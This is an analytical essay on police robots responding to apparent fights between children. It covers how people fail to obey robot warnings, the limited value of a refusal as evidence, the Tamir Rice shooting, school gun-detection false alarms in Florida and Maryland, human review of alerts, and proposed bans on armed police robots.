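Some people won't hear the robot's warning. A child may be deaf or wearing headphones. Lexipol (2019), an American company that provides policies and training for police, says that people under stress can miss even loud, clear sounds because their attention is on something else.

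Others hear the words but can't act on them quickly. They may not speak the language, or may be too young to understand the warning. An autistic child may need longer to take in a spoken instruction, and the robot's lights and loudspeaker may distress him so much that he can't respond at all. According to Police1, ambiguous commands are especially confusing for people who are drunk, mentally impaired or "emotionally keyed up". A frightened child may go rigid with his arms still locked around the other child, or may run away. The robot might log the first reaction as refusing to let go and the second as fleeing.

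A person acting in self-defence may understand the request and still have a good reason to ignore it, because the other person may hit him again if he lets go first.

Some people don't believe that the robot has any authority. Earlier research had found that people ignore robots that tell them off. For *Stop Ignoring Me! On Fighting the Trivialization of Social Robots*, Schneider, Liu and colleagues (2022) observed people in public places to find out why.

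Whether someone "refuses" a warning can also depend on how the robot drives, which has nothing to do with whether that person is hurting anyone. *Stop Doing it! Approaching Strategy for a Robot to Admonish Pedestrians* (2019) describes a robot that told people to stop using their phones while walking. The researchers first recorded how a guard walks up to people. When he meant to tell someone off, he moved slightly faster than when he was being friendly (1.3 metres per second instead of 1.1) and took a short cut at the end. Significantly more pedestrians gave way to the robot when it copied this approach. A brisk approach could also frighten the children in the park, so this result isn't a good reason to use one there.

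### When children treat the robot as a toy

Many children would rather find out what a robot does next than do what it asks. In a shopping mall, children swore at a social robot, repeatedly blocked its path and sometimes kicked and punched it, according to *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?*, a companion to *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić and colleagues, 2015). Neither polite nor strong words from the robot seemed to work well. Children abused it less when it moved to a safer place, such as a busier part of the mall, but then it couldn't do its job.

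Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, tested whether anger would work better. In their study, 23 children, one at a time, met a robot patrolling a room. Each child met four versions of the robot, which responded to being blocked with calm, fury, quiet anger or scolding. A researcher sometimes invited the children to get in the robot's way, but the team counted only what the children did without prompting.

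The children blocked the calm robot 4.65 times on average and the furious one 2.91 times, a drop of more than a third. The total time they spent blocking it didn't fall significantly, partly because a few children seemed not to care how angry it got. Quiet anger and scolding had no clear effect. One child lay down in front of the robot and pretended to sleep. Thirteen of the 23 children later spoke of curiosity or amusement, including one who said, "It was scary, but I wanted to hear what the robot would say."

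Another request from the robot rewards a child like that for ignoring the last one. The experiment suggests that many wrestling children might ignore a police robot, though it can't show how many, since these children were alone and weren't fighting. It also suggests that acting angrier wouldn't solve the problem. Nine of the children called the furious robot scary, and a victim in the park may already be terrified.

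### What a refusal is worth

In the earlier example of 1,000 bouts, a single alarm meant about a 15 per cent chance of an attack, because the detector flagged 9 real attacks and about 50 harmless bouts. Treat all the harmless ones as games, and suppose the robot asks everyone to let go. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the attackers and 30 per cent of the playing children fail to stop in time. (Nobody has measured either number.)

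About 5 attacks and 15 games continue after the warning. If 60 per cent of attackers and 30 per cent of playing children fail to stop, the likelihood ratio is 2, and by Bayes' rule a failure to stop raises the probability of an attack from 15 to only about 27 per cent. If half of the playing children fail to stop, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises to about 18 per cent.

The earlier example set the threshold for force at 90 per cent. For a refusal to raise the probability of an attack that far, its likelihood ratio would have to be about 50, meaning that attackers would have to ignore the robot about 50 times as often as playing children do. Even if every attacker ignored it, the ratio would be that high only if no more than about 2 in 100 playing children ignored it too.

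Three refusals would raise the probability of an attack to 59 per cent if each had a ratio of 2 and they were independent. But they aren't independent, because the same innocent cause can explain all three. A deaf child won't hear the third request either, and a child who thinks the robot is funny may find it even funnier by then. Hangzhou's traffic robots report people after three ignored reminders, but their cameras show that the bike is over the line, whether or not the rider heard the reminders. In the park, the robot would be using the refusals themselves as evidence of an attack. Repeating the request with a light or in another language would make a second refusal more informative, because it would remove some of the innocent explanations.

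Stopping is weak evidence of innocence as well. With the first set of numbers, 40 per cent of attackers and 70 per cent of playing children stop, so the probability of an attack falls from 15 to about 9 per cent. An attacker has good reasons to stop while a police robot is filming him, and he can call it a game and start again once the robot has gone. A calculating attacker may well comply more smoothly than his victim. The police trainer George T. Williams argues that shouting doesn't intimidate the people most likely to try to kill an officer, who use the time to weigh up their next move.

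Still, about four of the nine attacks stop after a warning, at least for a while, and the robot doesn't have to determine who started them. A warning is more useful for ending the contact than for identifying the aggressor.

A request to stop also does less good than the earlier calculation assumed. That calculation counted an ignored attack as 9 units of harm and an interrupted game as 1, so acting was worthwhile when the probability of an attack was above 10 per cent. If only 40 per cent of attackers stop when asked, a request prevents at most 3.6 of the 9 units on average, and the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 3.6), or about 22 per cent. A single alarm would then justify only something milder than a request to stop, such as asking whether everyone is all right.

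### How long it takes to obey

How many people fail to stop "in time" depends on how long the robot waits. Police1 breaks the delay into two parts:

response time = reaction time + movement time.

One estimate assumes that a suspect ordered to the ground takes 0.75 seconds to start processing the command. It adds 1.1 seconds for getting down, the average time people need to go from standing to lying face down as fast as they can. The total of 1.85 seconds is for someone who already has his hands up and is paying attention to the officer. The children in the park would need longer, because they have to notice the robot first and then untangle their arms and legs.

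Waiting longer can make a refusal stronger evidence of an attack. Suppose 60 per cent of attackers and 30 per cent of playing children are still fighting three seconds after the request, but only 50 per cent and 10 per cent are after ten seconds. The likelihood ratio is then 5 instead of 2, and a refusal raises the probability of an attack to about 48 per cent. At the earlier rate of 9 units of harm a minute, a victim would suffer about 1 more unit during the extra seven seconds. The longer wait may be justified when the attack is a few weak punches, but not when one child is choking the other.

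A countdown would be a poor way to use those seconds. Law Officer, a website for American police, argues that ultimatums put people under time pressure when fear, drink or mental illness makes it hard for them to understand. It cites a training guide from the Police Executive Research Forum that advises against statements like "Drop the knife, or I will shoot you".

Contradictory orders cause further delay. Lexipol advises that only one officer give commands, because a suspect may be unable to process two different ones. According to Williams, a second officer often starts shouting anyway, probably out of frustration. In the park, the robot might be saying "Step apart" while an arriving officer shouts "Don't move!" and a parent calls "Get up!", so the child can't obey all of them. The robot should therefore go quiet as soon as an officer speaks. It could also contradict itself, since "Stop"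 followed at once by "Step apart" tells people to keep still and then to move.

Police1 warns that compliance can also look like the start of an assault, and vice versa. A child who lets go of a headlock may pull his arm back as if to throw a punch. If he then puts his hands up, software like that used in the London station trial could treat this as aggression.

Officers often feel they can't wait to see whether an apparent attack is real. In a study of traffic stops that Police1 describes, officers recognised an armed threat in less than half a second but needed nearly two more seconds to move, draw and fire. Blair, Pollock and colleagues studied the same problem in *Reasonableness and Reaction Time*, with suspects who held a gun pointing down. An unarmed robot has much less reason to hurry, because no officer dies if it misjudges a movement towards itself.

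A 2016 conference study, *Assessment of Compliance Commands on Suspect Reactivity and Officer Response*, used a design that would suit police robots well. An officer spoke or yelled commands to civilians who were busy with something else, and the researchers recorded how the civilians reacted. An actor then copied the average startled reaction in front of police, so the researchers could see how officers responded. The abstract gives no results. It mentions a man with a BB gun whom police startled and shot in a Walmart, probably John Crawford III, whom an officer killed in Beavercreek, Ohio, in August 2014. Federal prosecutors found too little evidence to charge the officer, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Officials Close Review of Fatal Shooting of John Crawford III*.

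### Tamir Rice, 2014

Three months after Crawford's death, also in Ohio, a Cleveland police officer opened his car door and shot a 12-year-old boy within two seconds. The US Justice Department described the shooting when it closed its investigation in December 2020.

Tamir Rice had spent most of 22 November 2014 at a recreation center in a park. He had a toy airsoft pistol that looked almost exactly like a real one, and he sometimes pointed it at people. Someone called 911 about a "guy with a pistol" and said he was "probably a juvenile" and the gun was "probably fake". The dispatcher didn't tell the responding officers either of these things. The two officers believed a grown man was pointing a real gun at people in a playground.

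Tamir was sitting alone at a picnic table. He stood up about ten seconds before the shooting and walked towards the police car, which slid about 40 feet on the wet ground and stopped a short distance from him. Officer Timothy Loehmann got out while the car was still moving and fired twice. One shot hit Tamir in the abdomen and killed him.

Both officers said Loehmann told Tamir several times to show his hands, and that they saw Tamir reach for the gun. Police Magazine reported that none of the witnesses in the sheriff's investigation heard a warning before the shots, although police had said there were three orders. Mother Jones' *Tamir Rice Investigation Results Released by County Prosecutors* (2015) reported that one witness recalled hearing shots, then "Freeze let me see your hands", then another shot. She was about 315 feet away and remembered three shots, when there were two, so she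 could easily have missed an earlier shout. Common Dreams (2020) quoted a statement by Subodh Chandra, a lawyer for Tamir's family, who accused Loehmann of lying about the commands on the grounds that the car's window had been closed.

The park's surveillance video couldn't settle the matter. It had no sound and captured about two frames a second, with gaps of up to a full second, and the police car blocked part of the view. Four experts hired by the county prosecutor's office called the shooting reasonable, and three hired by the family called it unreasonable. The Justice Department concluded that it could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Tamir wasn't reaching for the toy, or that Loehmann had broken the law wilfully. That conclusion leaves open whether Tamir ever heard an order.

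Even if Loehmann gave every order he described, the orders had almost no chance of working. Saying "show your hands" three times takes about two seconds alone. If he began when he opened the door, he fired before Tamir could have heard the words, understood them and moved his hands far enough for anyone to see that he was obeying. If Loehmann began inside the car, Tamir had a little longer but was less likely to hear him. The experts agreed that Tamir's hands were near his waist. He might have been reaching for the toy, starting to show his hands or flinching from the car sliding towards him.

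A robot could at least keep a better record than that camera did, with sound, continuous video and the exact time of each request. It should also tell the officer about any doubts and how many seconds the child had to respond. An alert that reads "Subject refused to stop" and leaves out "probably playing" would repeat the dispatcher's mistake.

### Better questions once the contact stops

If the children let go, even for a moment, the robot's operator can look for better evidence than who moved. To question them separately, the robot could invite one child to come over, so that an officer can talk to him quietly through its speaker while the other waits out of earshot. "What were you two doing?" is a better question than "Were you playing?", because a frightened child can nod to the second without explaining anything. If they were playing, two friends should be able to describe the same game,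 including its rules, such as a zombie having to stay down for a count of ten.

Suppose that half of all victims ask for help when someone questions them in private, and that 5 per cent of playing children do so as a joke or to get a friend into trouble. A request for help then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability of an attack from 15 to about 65 per cent, far more than a refusal to stop does. (These numbers are invented too.)

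With the attacker standing next to them, perhaps only 15 per cent of victims would dare to ask for help. Victims would then be only three times as likely as playing children to ask, so a request would raise the probability of an attack from 15 to about 35 per cent. The answer "We're fine" would be almost worthless as evidence, because 85 per cent of victims and 95 per cent of playing children would give it. It would lower the probability from 15 to about 14 per cent.

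Questioning the victim in private doesn't remove all the pressure to say it was a game. He may have to face the same boy at school the next day, and if the attacker shouts "We're playing zombies!" as the robot arrives, the victim knows what answer the attacker wants him to give.

A person should do the questioning, since robots in public still lack basic social skills. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) analysed video of cleaning robots at a major airport and found that the robots, though technically capable, could disrupt the space because they couldn't interpret how people interact there. Detecting that a boy glanced at his friend before answering would be much harder for a robot than working around people in an airport.

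The operator can also watch whether the two stay together, though the robot has just made this cue less reliable by asking them to separate. The robot could tell them they're free to carry on, then move back and keep filming. If they start wrestling again, the video may show the invitation to play that the robot missed the first time, and whether both go back willingly. But an attacker may also start again, and a victim may stay because the attacker is his brother and they have to walk home together. Two friends may leave separately because the robot has spoiled their game.

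A nearby adult may know whether the two children are friends, and can comfort a frightened child better than a machine can. But the robot can't easily check whether a man who says he is the father is telling the truth, or whether he is the person the child fears most. Even a real parent may not have seen how the scuffle began. The operator should ask the adult what they saw before mentioning an attack, because a question like "Is that boy hurting your son?" could change how a worried parent remembers what happened.

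## The human check, and who may authorise force

Whatever the children do after the robot's warning, a person has to decide what happens next. That person will probably sit in a control room and see only what the robot sends. No published study seems to have measured how well remote reviewers judge fight alarms from a robot. The nearest evidence comes from American schools, where software scans footage from ordinary security cameras for guns and people check its alerts. Twice in late 2025, police rushed to a school after an alert had gone through human review and found a pupil with a harmless object.

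### What the reviewer receives

One of these systems comes from Omnilert, a company in Virginia. Its alerts can include video, an enlarged picture with the suspected weapon highlighted, and the alert's current status, according to Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026). Another company, ZeroEyes, sends images to its headquarters, where an employee decides whether the weapon is real, according to News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025).

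In both systems, reviewers know before they look that the software has found a possible gun. An alarm from the park could work the same way, showing the operator a five-second clip with a box around the two children, the word "assault" and a score of 0.95. In the earlier example, that score meant only about a 16 per cent chance of an attack, but a busy operator is unlikely to work that out in her head.

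In The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, who has studied school security systems, argues that reviewers will err on the side of calling something a weapon if a computer has labelled it one and seconds may count. This is his opinion, not a measurement, but a rough calculation shows how much it could matter.

The detector in the earlier example raised 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones. A reviewer who misjudged a quarter of attacks and a quarter of games would pass on about 7 of the true alarms and 12 or 13 of the false ones. Now suppose the word "assault" makes her readier to agree, so that she confirms 90 per cent of the attacks and 60 per cent of the games. Officers would get about 8 true alarms and 30 false ones. The label would save one more attack from being dismissed, but it would also send officers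 to more than twice as many games. A confirmed alarm would mean a 21 per cent chance of an attack, compared with 35 per cent without the label. (These numbers are invented.)

A control room could reduce this effect with little extra work by showing the reviewer the clip without the box, label or score, recording what she thinks is happening, and only then revealing the software's result. It could also mix in old clips with known answers, including plenty of play fights, because the police would not otherwise know how often their reviewers are wrong.

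None of this helps with an attack that the software misses. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which had Omnilert's software. The gunman was too far from the cameras for the software to detect his weapon, according to CNN reporting cited by The Washington Post. A reviewer who can correct the software's false alarms still won't see an attack it misses unless she is also watching the ordinary video.

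### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes flagged someone in a corridor at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The company says trained employees review every alert before it goes out. Police heard that a man in camouflage was holding a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle", and the school went into lockdown.

An officer searched classrooms and found nobody. Then dispatchers told him the rifle might be a band instrument. He went to the band room, where pupils were hiding, and found a student with a clarinet. The boy was dressed as a military character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas dress-up day. News 6 obtained the police report, which mentions a tactical vest as well as the camouflage. So the reviewer had seen a costume and a pose that both suggested a gunman, and nothing in the picture showed that it was dress-up day.

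The first human check failed because the company's reviewer confirmed the software's mistake. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, disputes that it was a mistake. He told The Washington Post that the picture strongly resembled a shooter and that sending the police was better than not sending them. He also said that superintendents and police chiefs want an alert even if there is only "a fraction of a doubt".

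Alaimo's threshold is defensible. If missing a gunman is far worse than locking down a school for nothing, a reviewer should alert the police even in doubtful cases. The officer also needs to know how likely a gun is, since a small chance is a good reason to send someone to look but a very poor reason to shoot. An officer who hears only "suspected weapon" can't tell whether the reviewer was nearly certain or just being careful.

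A second look corrected the mistake. Someone could have looked again before the lockdown, but that would have delayed the response to what might have been a shooting. The reviewer in the park case wouldn't face this trade-off, because she could send an officer and keep watching while the officer was on the way, then call to say that the children had swapped places and were laughing.

The student told police he did not realise he was holding the clarinet like a weapon, but after the lockdown the school asked parents to speak to their children about the dangers of pretending to have one. If a detector and its reviewer mistook play wrestling in a park for an attack, the wrestlers could likewise be lectured for that mistake.

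### A bag of crisps in Maryland

Seven weeks before the clarinet alert, reviewers in Baltimore County, Maryland, had reached the right answer within two minutes, and police still drew their guns on a teenager. Taki Allen, who was 16, had been eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School while he and his friends waited for a lift home from football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline for the evening of 20 October:

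- **7.04:** Omnilert issues an alert.
- **7.05 to 7.06:** Two school safety managers and a facilitator working with the police review the alert and cancel it.
- **7.17:** The school's principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours.
- **7.23:** The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

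Omnilert's staff had reviewed the alert first and passed it on. The school system's staff then caught the error and cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't know that. She had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that zooming in on a phone this way could cause someone to overlook the cancellation, according to The Banner, a Baltimore newspaper. The principal told investigators that she had tried to contact safety staff, and that she noticed the cancellation only after the police told her they had cleared the grounds.

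Under the school system's rules, principals received these alerts only for their information, and the safety department decided whether to call the police. But anyone who receives a picture of a possible gun can call the police. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the police. If each recipient had a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of missing a cancellation and acting on the alert, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26 per cent.

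Four students sued in November 2026, alleging that officers ordered them to their knees at gunpoint, handcuffed them and searched them. Their complaint also alleges that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90 per cent, and that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the alert. If so, the screenshot was an especially risky way to pass on the alert, because it could not show a later cancellation.

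By the time the report reached the precinct, it described a suspicious person with a weapon. It omitted that the only evidence came from software and that three people had already rejected that evidence. Allen told WMAR that about eight police cars arrived (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

In the school system, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that its software flagged, and fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that then reached the schools required a call to the police, so fewer than 1 in 2,500 flagged objects needed the police. Matthews points out that the rest weren't all errors, because some were replica guns or objects worth a closer look. Even so, nearly every alert ends in a cancellation, which has to reach everyone who saw the alert.

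The inspector general also found that the software showed no bias, because it detects objects and doesn't use race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white. The inspector general's reasoning doesn't cover the principal's decision, and it doesn't rule out bias in the software either. A detector can make more mistakes about one group without receiving any information about race, much as the models in the home-camera study treated neighbourhoods differently.

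Investigators could not confirm that staff had attended training on the system, because the schools provided no attendance logs. They recommended training twice a year, a review of how many people receive alerts, and use of Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The school system agreed to adopt the recommendations. The students' lawsuit alleges that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols" against false alerts (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*).

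A police robot's alarm should be easier to cancel than this one was. The control room could send officers a link to a live page that updates for everyone at once. The alarm could also expire after a few minutes unless someone renewed it, since a fight is usually over by then.

Speed is a harder problem. Two minutes is a quick review for a school gun alert, but the attack in the earlier example lasted only one minute, so it would be over before the reviewer finished. The robot should therefore ask "Is everyone all right?" while she is still looking at the clip.

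### What the officer has been told

The message officers receive can change what they do when they arrive. The criminologist Paul Taylor tested this in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2020), an experiment with 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator. Officers relied heavily on the dispatcher's information when they faced someone who might be armed, and wrong information significantly increased mistaken shootings.

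A simulator can't reproduce the fear or the consequences of a real encounter, so the effect may be larger or smaller on the street. But its direction is consistent with the Tamir Rice shooting, in which the officers never heard that the gun was "probably fake".

A reviewer's confirmation could make this problem worse. An officer may treat "the system detected an assault and an operator confirmed it" as two independent reports, although both came from the same five seconds of video. The reviewer's message should describe what is visible and leave out the conclusion: "Two children wrestling, one pinned. Could be play. No weapon seen." It should also state what the reviewer is asking for. Confirming an alarm means someone should look at the scene and shouldn't count as permission to use force.

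### A robot has no life to protect

Human officers often use force because they fear for their own lives. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued that a military robot could be more cautious than a soldier because it doesn't need to protect itself when it is unsure about a target. The same argument seems to apply to police robots, since a robot that waits before using force puts only itself at risk.

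This is a good argument for sending a robot ahead of an officer, but a weak one for arming it. An unarmed robot can wait just as long, and it can give the officer time and distance without being able to shoot anyone by mistake. The argument also depends on the robot being the one in danger. In the park, a child is in danger, and the risk to the child grows while the robot waits.

Asaro, writing about police robots in particular, uses the term "deadly design problem" for the question of whether, and how, to build a robot that can choose violence. His main objection is that the law on police force is much harder to automate than recognising a gesture.

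In the case of the two wrestling children, an officer would generally have to judge that the child on top poses an immediate threat before lawfully using force on him. The officer would also want to know the child's intentions, which are as hard to read on video as the force of his blows. Force must also be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would have worked in time.

Necessity may be the hardest of the three for a machine to learn. It depends on what would have happened if the officer had only shouted, or had waited five more seconds, and no video can show that. A developer who can label a clip "punch" or "hug" still has no reliable way to label it "force was necessary". Models have improved a lot since Asaro wrote in 2016, but better recognition of punches doesn't supply this information.

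Human officers can't know what would have happened either, and they sometimes make serious mistakes. But a court can question an officer about what he saw and believed, and punish him. Asaro called on researchers in human-robot interaction to stop designing robots that use violence against people, and consider laws and ethical codes against such robots.

### When nobody else is near

The case for letting a robot use force is strongest when a victim is being badly hurt and the nearest officer is many minutes away. Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023), in *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, begin with the murder of Kitty Genovese, who was stabbed in a residential area in 1964. By their account, local residents failed to hear, ignored or misunderstood her cries for half an hour. They argue that a passing delivery or cleaning robot could have helped, because it can be out at any hour and people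 can repair or replace it.

Robot self-defence here means a robot's use of force to protect a person in its care from immediate physical danger when that person can't safely retreat. The name is a little confusing, since the robot isn't defending itself. Before using force, the robot could call the police, sound a siren, film the attacker, try to calm or distract him, or get in his way. The hard case is when the attacker and victim are pressed together, the blows are fast and deadly, and none of these milder steps works.

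Cooney and colleagues also surveyed people online in Japan and the United States, varying the robot's body and its use of force. Participants accepted the idea of a robot defending people, with some cultural differences.

This is useful evidence that the public doesn't reject the idea outright, but much weaker evidence that people would accept a real police robot using force, because the scenario already establishes who is attacking whom. A fairer question for the park would be whether people would accept a robot that usually defends the victim but sometimes attacks him.

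The argument depends on how bad each error is. The earlier 90 per cent threshold for force was based on the assumption that using force on playing children was nine times as bad as withholding it during an attack. If a victim may die and no officer can arrive in time, so that withholding force is just as bad as using it wrongly, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 1), or 50 per cent. A robot that was 90 per cent sure of the attack and 90 per cent sure of the attacker would be 81 per cent sure overall, which is above the new threshold.

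But the models tested on A³Bench averaged only 44 per cent on single-fact questions such as who the aggressor was. If the robot identified the attacker that poorly, its overall probability of being right would be about 40 per cent, and force would do more harm than good on average. The strongest new models may well do better. A maker using this argument would need to show that its model does, on fights where the victim hits back.

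The milder steps that Cooney and colleagues list mostly avoid this problem. A siren or a call to the police helps the victim even if the robot has mistaken him for the aggressor. Moving between the two people is riskier, because the robot might block the victim's escape.

The Policing Project's proposed ban on blocking a person's way would rule that out too. The same rule would stop police robots from deliberately touching people without their consent, or pushing an object into them. Its exception for hazards seems meant more for dangers like downed power lines than for attackers. On that reading, a heavy robot standing next to a child being choked could only talk, film and make a noise. The restriction would sometimes leave a victim seriously harmed, though it would also stop robots from dragging apart friends who are play fighting.

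### Armed robots so far

In the best-known case of police using force by robot, Dallas police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot in 2016 and killed a sniper with it after negotiations broke down. *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022) reports that this was the first time American police had killed a suspect with a robot. The situation was very different from a scuffle in a park. Human officers had identified the target and decided to kill him before the robot carried the bomb to him.

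Later the same year, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to take a gun from a barricaded suspect, as Isaacs and colleagues report. This example is more encouraging because the robot removed the danger without injuring anyone. In both cases, police knew the man was armed and dangerous before they sent in the robot, so neither case tests whether a robot can tell who is dangerous.

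In 2022, San Francisco approved a policy that let police use robots for deadly force, then reversed it within days after a public backlash. The reversal made San Francisco the first city to ban deadly force by police robots, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Police in Oakland had sought similar powers and also backed down.

Less-lethal weapons may spread more easily because they sound safer. Police outside the United States have used robots with pepper spray, tear gas, paintballs and electric shock devices. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced a Taser drone for mass shootings in 2022 and then paused the project. It later bought a company whose drones can carry a "sound distraction system" that fires five bursts of 165 decibels. A handgun shot reaches about 140 decibels, so each burst has roughly 300 times the sound intensity. If police used the system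 on two children who were play fighting, it might damage their hearing.

Schools are the newest market. Campus Guardian Angel, an American company, planned trials in Georgia and Florida for autumn 2026, with drones that can swarm around a school shooter, crash into him and spray him with irritants. Remote pilots fly the drones, so people still choose the target.

EFF objects that nobody has shown the drones would stop a real shooter. The demonstrations it has seen online mostly show drones crashing into stationary mannequins in controlled settings. It also warns that a gunman who fires at a small moving drone could hit people fleeing behind it.

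Those are serious objections, but tests on mannequins also leave out the judgment that matters most for a police robot, which is telling an attacker from someone like a teacher wrestling a gun away from a pupil. The pilot would have to recognise the teacher on a video feed in the middle of a panic, with much less time than the reviewers in Baltimore County had.

### Rules, bills and bans

The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on all robot force against people, lethal or less-lethal. One reason it gives is that American policing lacks effective oversight and the law often shields officers from liability for wrongdoing. The other is that researchers know too little about how armed robots affect people. During the moratorium, a task force could study the subject and work out what safeguards a robot that can use force would need.

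Its guidance gives serious weight to the opposing argument that a robot with a less-lethal weapon could let officers deal with a suspect from a safe distance and avoid using their guns. But distance may also make force easier to use, because the operator sees the suspect on a screen. Weapons could misfire, and someone could hack the robot. Nobody seems to have measured whether remote operators use more force, but the police-dog study described earlier is a reason to check, because the supposedly gentler dogs bit more often.

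EFF wants a permanent ban on drones and ground robots using force, including pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers and deliberate collisions. It also wants cities and states not to buy armed machines. San Francisco's rule is too narrow by this standard because it bans only deadly force.

EFF argues that whether police robots are armed currently depends too much on what manufacturers are willing to sell. In 2026 the chief executive of Skydio, a major supplier of police drones, said the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. He was answering a question about the military, so EFF's fear that police drones will be armed too is an inference.

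In November 2026, Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, wrote that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. That is slightly too sweeping. North Dakota passed a law in 2015 that bans lethal weapons on police drones, though it leaves room for less-lethal ones. Most of the broader protections are still only proposals:

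| State | Proposal | What it would mean for police |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Senate bill S 3049 | Bans armed robots, robots that may cause injury and surveillance robots |
| Montana | A bill against weaponised robots | Covers everyone, including local police |
| Massachusetts | House No. 5444 | Allows armed robots without a warrant wherever an officer would need none |
| California | A ban on weaponised drones | Had no exception for police; the governor vetoed it |

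The New York Senate's *S 3049* (2025) would go furthest, because its ban on surveillance would also keep an unarmed patrol robot out of the park. The bill was in committee in January 2026. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a separate New York proposal that would restrict only civilians, as well as the Montana bill.

In a statement quoted by Police Magazine, Governor Gavin Newsom explained his California veto by saying that police sometimes use remote-controlled robots with less-lethal force to drive out armed suspects who have barricaded themselves in. That is a reasonable argument for an exception at sieges, but not for a patrol robot with pepper spray. A legislature could ban the patrol robot and still allow the exception.

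The Massachusetts Legislature's *House No. 5444* takes a different approach to warrants, basing them on what a human officer could do in the same place. It would also let people sue for damages. Isaacs and colleagues raise a similar possibility for the law in general, that courts could apply the existing rules on officers' conduct to robots.

Those rules would need at least one change. American courts judge an officer's force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene, and they make allowances for split-second decisions in dangerous situations. An operator in a control room is in no danger. If courts gave the operator the same allowance, the police would keep a legal excuse for haste even though one of the main reasons for it was gone. The operator may still have to hurry to save a victim, so a court should consider the danger to the victim and ignore any danger to the robot.

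A law could also require a human to authorise each use of force, but that wouldn't achieve much if the human only had to press a button next to a label and a score. Several people reviewed the Kenwood alert, and it still ended with drawn guns. A useful rule would name the officer who decides and require that officer to watch live video with sound and the footage from the minute before the alarm. The officer would have to record who the aggressor seems to be, what milder steps the robot has tried and why waiting would be worse. Each approval would cover one action against one person and lapse within seconds, or immediately if the connection dropped or the two people separated.
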